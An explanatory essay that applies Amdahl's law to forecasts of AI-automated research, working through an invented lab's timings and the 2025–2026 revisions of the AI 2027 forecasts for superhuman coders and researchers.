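When a lab speeds up part of its work, the rest still takes as long as before. Amdahl's law turns this into a formula. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors, but it applies to any work whose steps follow one another:

S = 1 ÷ Σ(fᵢ ÷ sᵢ)

For each step, *f* is its share of the original total time, and *s* is how many times faster it has become. Σ means the sum over all steps, and S is the overall speedup. A step that hasn't sped up has an *s* of 1, so it still takes its full share of the original time.

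### The bet against Amdahl's law

Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025) that *AI 2027*'s progress multipliers, which climb from 5 to 2,000, hold only if AI speeds up nearly everything a lab does. The table shows how little of a lab's work could stay at human speed, even if the rest took no time.

| Progress multiplier | Most work that could stay at human speed | Hours in a 2,000-hour working year |
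|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 400 |
| 25 | 4% | 80 |
| 250 | 0.4% | 8 |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

Newman calls this "pricing to perfection", an investor's phrase for a share price that is justified only if everything goes well. In his experience, Amdahl's law often becomes a problem even when engineers are only trying to double a system's speed.

He also thought the forecast left out much of what labs do. Besides designing, running and analysing experiments, their staff clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs, test models for safety and try them out informally to see whether anything feels wrong. He expected this list to grow, because fields such as law and business planning may each need their own training data and their own experts to judge the results. Some of this work is bound to be harder to automate than the rest.

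Kokotajlo and Lifland had already replied to critics that a lab can make up for slow steps by choosing better experiments. Newman doubted this for two reasons. First, the reply treats progress as speed multiplied by the quality of choices, so a gain in one can replace a gain in the other. But a lab does many different things, and better choices will not make up for slowness in all of them. Second, he expected AI to become good at choosing experiments long after it became good at running them, so the help would come late. The forecasters' own ladder supports this second point, since it puts research taste after coding.

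In the discussion under the essay, Ryan Greenblatt told Newman that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to be better than people at "basically everything except vision", though he later softened "has to". This startled Newman, who had taken the milestone to mean the work of someone with the job title of AI researcher. He agreed that his point about Amdahl's law depended mainly on that narrower reading. He then questioned the human-only years instead, because an AI that can do so much should take longer to build.

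Lifland's answer was less sweeping than Greenblatt's. He wrote that the milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers currently do to improve AI's research abilities, but that data collection probably needed separate treatment. He had not put much effort into deciding which activities to include. He considered the choice less important than Newman did, because he expected AI to improve more evenly across activities and research taste to carry over between fields.

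Greenblatt also argued that if 1% of the work stays at human speed, the lab can go at most 100 times as fast, but if AI does that 1% only as well as a person and 30 times as fast, the limit rises to 3,000. Newman replied that AI might for some time be plainly bad at certain activities, and that many fast agents that choose experiments poorly could be worth very little. Such agents would not count as SARs, so his reply applies to the period before that milestone, when AI speeds up some of the lab's work and people still do the rest.

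Another commenter pointed out that Newman had hardly mentioned chips. The commenter imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, and expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast. Newman's arguments seemed to apply equally to mathematics, so the commenter concluded that any special obstacle in AI research had to be computing power. But the copies do all the work of mathematics, including checking one another's proofs, so no step stays at human speed. Newman doubted that every step in a lab would speed up this way.

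One reply was that a company whose researchers thought and wrote code 100 times as slowly as real ones would surely fall far behind, so a company with much faster researchers should pull equally far ahead. But by Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that don't get faster limit the overall speedup. Suppose people's work takes 75 days of a 100-day project and experiments take the other 25. If people become 100 times as slow, the project takes about 75 times as long. If they become 100 times as fast, it still takes almost 26 days, a speedup of only 3.9.

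AI could already speed up a few tasks enormously, so Newman proposed testing the forecast by watching whether the gains spread. His objections would look weak if a steadily wider range of research tasks became at least somewhat faster. The forecast would look too optimistic if large gains stayed within a few tasks, or if people had to supervise as much as ever. The figures from 2026 mostly weaken his objections, since Claude now leads a fast-growing share of Anthropic's research, although people still supervise and approve that work.

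### An invented lab

Numbers for a whole lab make the dispute easier to judge. Suppose a typical project takes 100 days when people do everything. The table shows how long each part takes as AI does more of the work, always 30 times as fast as the people it replaces.

| Days spent on | People only | AI codes | AI also chooses experiments and handles data | AI also reviews | AI also approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
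| Coding | 35 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Experiment runs | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Choosing and interpreting experiments | 15 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Data and infrastructure | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Review | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Approval | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 100 | 66.2 | 29.5 | 19.8 | 15.0 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Experiment runs become only twice as fast. AI can catch bugs before a run starts and stop a hopeless run early, but it does not make the chips faster.

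If AI does only the coding, the lab works 1.5 times as fast. Even an AI that coded 1,000 times as fast as a person would raise that figure only to 1.54. The lab speeds up much more when AI also chooses the experiments and looks after the data. In that case, people spend 15 days on review and approval, which is half of the remaining time.

Human approval takes five days throughout the lab's automation, but handing it to AI speeds up projects much more near the end. If the lab automated approval first and changed nothing else, projects would go about 5% faster. If it automated approval last, they would go about a third faster. Looking at the whole lab therefore lowers the estimated gain from early milestones and raises the estimated gain from the last few handovers. A lab could therefore automate most of its work and still be well short of its top speed.

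The 1.5 is not directly comparable with Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder (SC), because they also counted gains from using chips better, which the invented lab gets only once AI starts choosing experiments. Their figure may be right if code is all that prevents a lab from using its chips well. But people at that stage still decide which experiments to run and which team gets the chips, so for the figure to hold, they would also have to make those decisions much faster.

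### From a speedup to a date

A smaller early speedup has a large effect on dates. Suppose a step needs L human-only years of research, and that the multiplier rises by a steady percentage from *a* at the start to *b* at the end. Each piece of work takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that moment. Adding up all the pieces gives the calendar time, T:

T = L × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

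Here ln is the natural logarithm. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the step from SC to SAR at four human-only years. Their multipliers and those of the invented lab give:

From 5 to 25: 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.4 years

From 1.5 to 6.7: 4 × (0.667 − 0.149) ÷ 1.50 ≈ 1.4 years

The step therefore takes nearly 17 months rather than five. Most of that time passes early, while the lab is still slow. The first year's worth of human-only work takes nearly seven months, and the last takes about two. Doubling the speedup at the start, from 1.5 to 3, would shorten the step from 1.4 years to 0.9, whereas doubling the speedup at the end would shorten it only to 1.1. The forecast for this step is therefore more sensitive to the SC's multiplier than to the SAR's.

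Even the 1.4-year estimate assumes that AI has taken over approval by the end of the step, which the definition of a SAR does not require. If people still handle approval, the multiplier reaches 5.0 and the step takes 1.6 years. If they also still handle review, the multiplier reaches 3.4 and the step takes 1.8 years.

T grows in proportion to L in the formula, so with multipliers of 5 and 25, Greenblatt's broad definition of a SAR would have to raise the human-only years from four to about 14 for the step to last 1.4 years. A forecaster who thinks the broad definition adds less than ten years of work should still expect a faster step than in the invented lab.

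The invented lab can never go more than eight times as fast, because experiment runs would still take 12.5 days even if everything else took no time. At that limit, the later step from SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which would take 19 human-only years, would still take well over two years, compared with 0.3 years in the original forecast. The example leaves out several things that could determine whether this limit holds.

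### What the invented lab leaves out

Better research choices increase the speedup. In the table, AI chooses experiments faster than people do but no better. If its choices also made each project twice as valuable, the speedup would double from 3.4 to 6.8, even though no project would finish sooner. Newman describes this possibility in *When Decades Become Days*, a longer commentary on the scenario. Even staff with good taste choose experiments with mixed success, so an AI with superhuman taste could find more experiments that succeed, and ones with more valuable results. Taste matters most for the SIAR, where a large enough gain could raise a lab's speedup far above the limit of eight. It matters little for the SC because people still choose the experiments.

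Overlap between stages can lower or raise the speedup. Engineers often write code for the next experiment while the current one runs. If 15 of the 35 days of coding overlap with runs, the project takes 85 days before coding gets faster and about 66 after, a speedup of 1.3 instead of 1.5. But agents can also start a second project while a manager thinks about the first. Each project still has to wait, but the lab loses less from the delay.

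Overlap matters even more for the chips. The table covers one project, which at top speed would use the chips for 12.5 of every 15 days, up from 25 of every 100. If four teams had been sharing the chips and keeping them fully busy, that would leave little chip time for the other three. The lab as a whole could finish only twice as many projects as before, because each one needs half as much chip time. Its progress would probably be between 2 and 6.7 times the old pace, depending on how much it learned from one fast line of research compared with four slow ones.

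Reorganisation eventually raises the speedup, but it may lower it at first. Engineers who no longer write code could help with reviews. If they halved the time reviews take, the speedup with people still in charge of review and approval would rise from 3.4 to 4.1. The lab might also find that some reviews had never caught anything and drop them. But people would have to work out new procedures, and mistakes during the change could take up more time than the old procedures did.

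A lab with almost unlimited labour could also raise its speedup by shifting to research that needs less compute and relies more on thinking and coding than on large experiments. The AI Futures Project says its model leaves out this shift. If the shift halved the remaining time for runs, the invented lab's top speedup would rise from 6.7 to 11.4. Forethought notes that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so runs could keep getting faster on the same chips.

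Another argument is that labs will adapt their research to suit AI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), starts from the hundreds of well-defined mathematical problems AI has recently solved. Critics such as the philosopher Toby Ord reply that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while a lab mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or models smarter. An AI that tried thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be very valuable to a lab. As an example, he cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

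If Patel is right, the 15 days of choosing and interpreting could shrink before AI has good taste. But testing a training recipe takes much more compute than checking a proof. Trying thousands of recipes would lengthen the part of the project that is hardest to speed up, unless small experiments reliably predicted what would work in a large model. The nine copies of Claude did very well on a scored problem, but their success did not carry over to Anthropic's production system, which is a reason to doubt that small experiments would be that reliable.

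On balance, the omissions probably make the example underestimate the speedup in the later stages, where better choices and more efficient experiments could matter a lot. They affect the figure for coding alone less.

### December 2025: later dates

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* went through a similar correction. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for full automation of coding back by three to five years. With Lifland's median settings, the new model reached SC in December 2031. The old one had given January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how fast the length of the coding tasks AI could manage was growing. Measured from the earlier date, the delay came from four changes:

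- Smaller speedups from AI before it reached SC added about two years.
- Treating experiment compute as a separate input added about one year.
- Slower expected growth in a lab's chips and staff added about one year.
- New settings, mostly for the growth in task length, added about one year.

The two-year change came partly from the old model's failure to allow for diminishing returns and partly from how it interpolated speedups between 2025 and SC. The old model measured AI progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. An AI halfway to SC on this scale got half of the final speedup on a logarithmic scale. If the multiplier starts near 1 and ends at 5, the halfway figure is the square root of 5, or about 2.2. The new model gives much lower values. About half of the difference came from a bug in the old model, and the other half came from an optimistic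 choice of interpolation method.

So three of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding was automated, or from recognising that labour cannot do everything without chips. The invented lab moves the estimates in the same direction. The forecasters also said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had.

Lifland set his own median later than the model's, at mid-2032, partly to allow for unknown mistakes, as he had been glad to have done the first time. For takeoff, the model gave a 43% chance of getting from an automated coder (AC) to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60%, mainly because AI might speed up chip design and production, and labs might turn to research that needed less compute.

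### August 2026: retraining and unknown delays

A new algorithm doesn't improve any lab's AI workers until the lab has trained a model that uses it. The August 2026 revision accounted for this delay by simulating the leading company's training run, whereas earlier versions had applied each improvement immediately. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Halstead set a six-month minimum for takeoff in a quarter of his simulations to allow for other steps that the model may have missed. The model also leaves out faster chip production, which could shorten takeoff, so he gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit.

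The forecasters also changed how they predicted the AC. They had relied on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would be enough to replace a company's engineers. Now they gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that the gain above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an AC at an uplift of 20:

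Doublings needed: log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

Time needed: 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

That leads to an AC in about May 2028. The full model also includes AI speeding up the work that produces better AI.

Halstead raised a possible problem with this method. AI might become technically able to do the coding before people can trust its judgement and motives. Distrust already limits uplift, so the current trend includes some of its effect. But if trust improved more slowly than technical skill, the trend could flatten just before AI was ready to replace the engineers. The invented lab would then keep its ten days of review long after AI could have taken them over.

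### November 2026: a surprise from Anthropic

Less than three months later, the dates moved much earlier. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. The same calculation gives about 1.6 when it starts from METR's main estimate of 1.9, and 1.7 when it starts from exactly 2. Lifland and colleagues put this speedup five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November.

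A 1.7-fold speedup may sound modest, but it takes far more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because faster researchers bring neither larger training runs nor more chips for experiments. Better software has to make up the difference. With Redwood Research's rough formulas, the steps are:

Software progress needed: (1.7 − 1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 2.05 times as fast

Labour uplift needed: 2.05^(1 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 3.7

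A labour uplift of 1.7 would increase the overall pace only about 1.2-fold. The result depends on how much labour matters compared with chips. Across the range Redwood Research finds plausible for this, a 1.7-fold overall speedup would require a labour uplift of about 2.8 to 11.

The uplift needed to double progress may be higher than these formulas suggest, because a faster lab runs out of easy ideas sooner. Cotra explains that labs used to offset the growing difficulty of research by adding people and chips, but hiring does not speed up when progress does. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to stop the lab from slowing down. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, close to her estimate of 10 for a doubling of progress. This is only weak support for her estimate, since staff may well overestimate the uplift.

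Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people. If the estimate is right, a lab that moves at 1.7 times its natural pace has therefore changed far more than its coding. The invented lab supports the same conclusion, because its software research goes 1.5 times as fast when AI does all the coding, while Anthropic's would have to go about twice as fast.

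Lifland and colleagues then made new forecasts for the SAR in several ways.

| What they extended or used | Forecast for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Recent gains in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Shares of Anthropic's research at each automation level | Late 2027 |
| Software speedup for each point gained on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
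| Their full model, keeping only simulations that matched the 1.7 | February 2027 |

All of them now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest, gave only even odds of one arriving before 2029. Patel's views changed just as quickly. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected AI as good as the best human researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months.

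The agreement between the methods in the table is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them extrapolate from what happened at one company over about a year. If Anthropic sped up partly because it found a better way to train its models, as nostalgebraist suspects, that part of the gain might not recur. Several of the trends would then be too steep for the same reason.

The earliest date is also the least robust. To get it, Lifland and colleagues ran the model with many settings and kept only the simulations that had reached a speedup of 1.7 by November 2026. Few did, so the forecast depends on a small, unusual group in which AI's research taste had typically matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the simulations that fitted both figures were accelerating less steeply.

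The forecast from automation levels comes closest to treating the lab as the unit, since it tracks the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads and the share that people still direct. But it has to extrapolate well beyond the data. Anthropic had reported no fully autonomous research, so nobody knows how quickly AI moves from leading research under supervision to working without it. That change depends on trust and authority as well as ability, and a company may take much longer to hand over final approvals to AI than it took to hand over coding.

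Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, though they urge companies to do so. A lab could slow down by keeping people in charge of review and approval even after AI could do both. In the invented lab, this would cut the speedup from 6.7 to 3.4.
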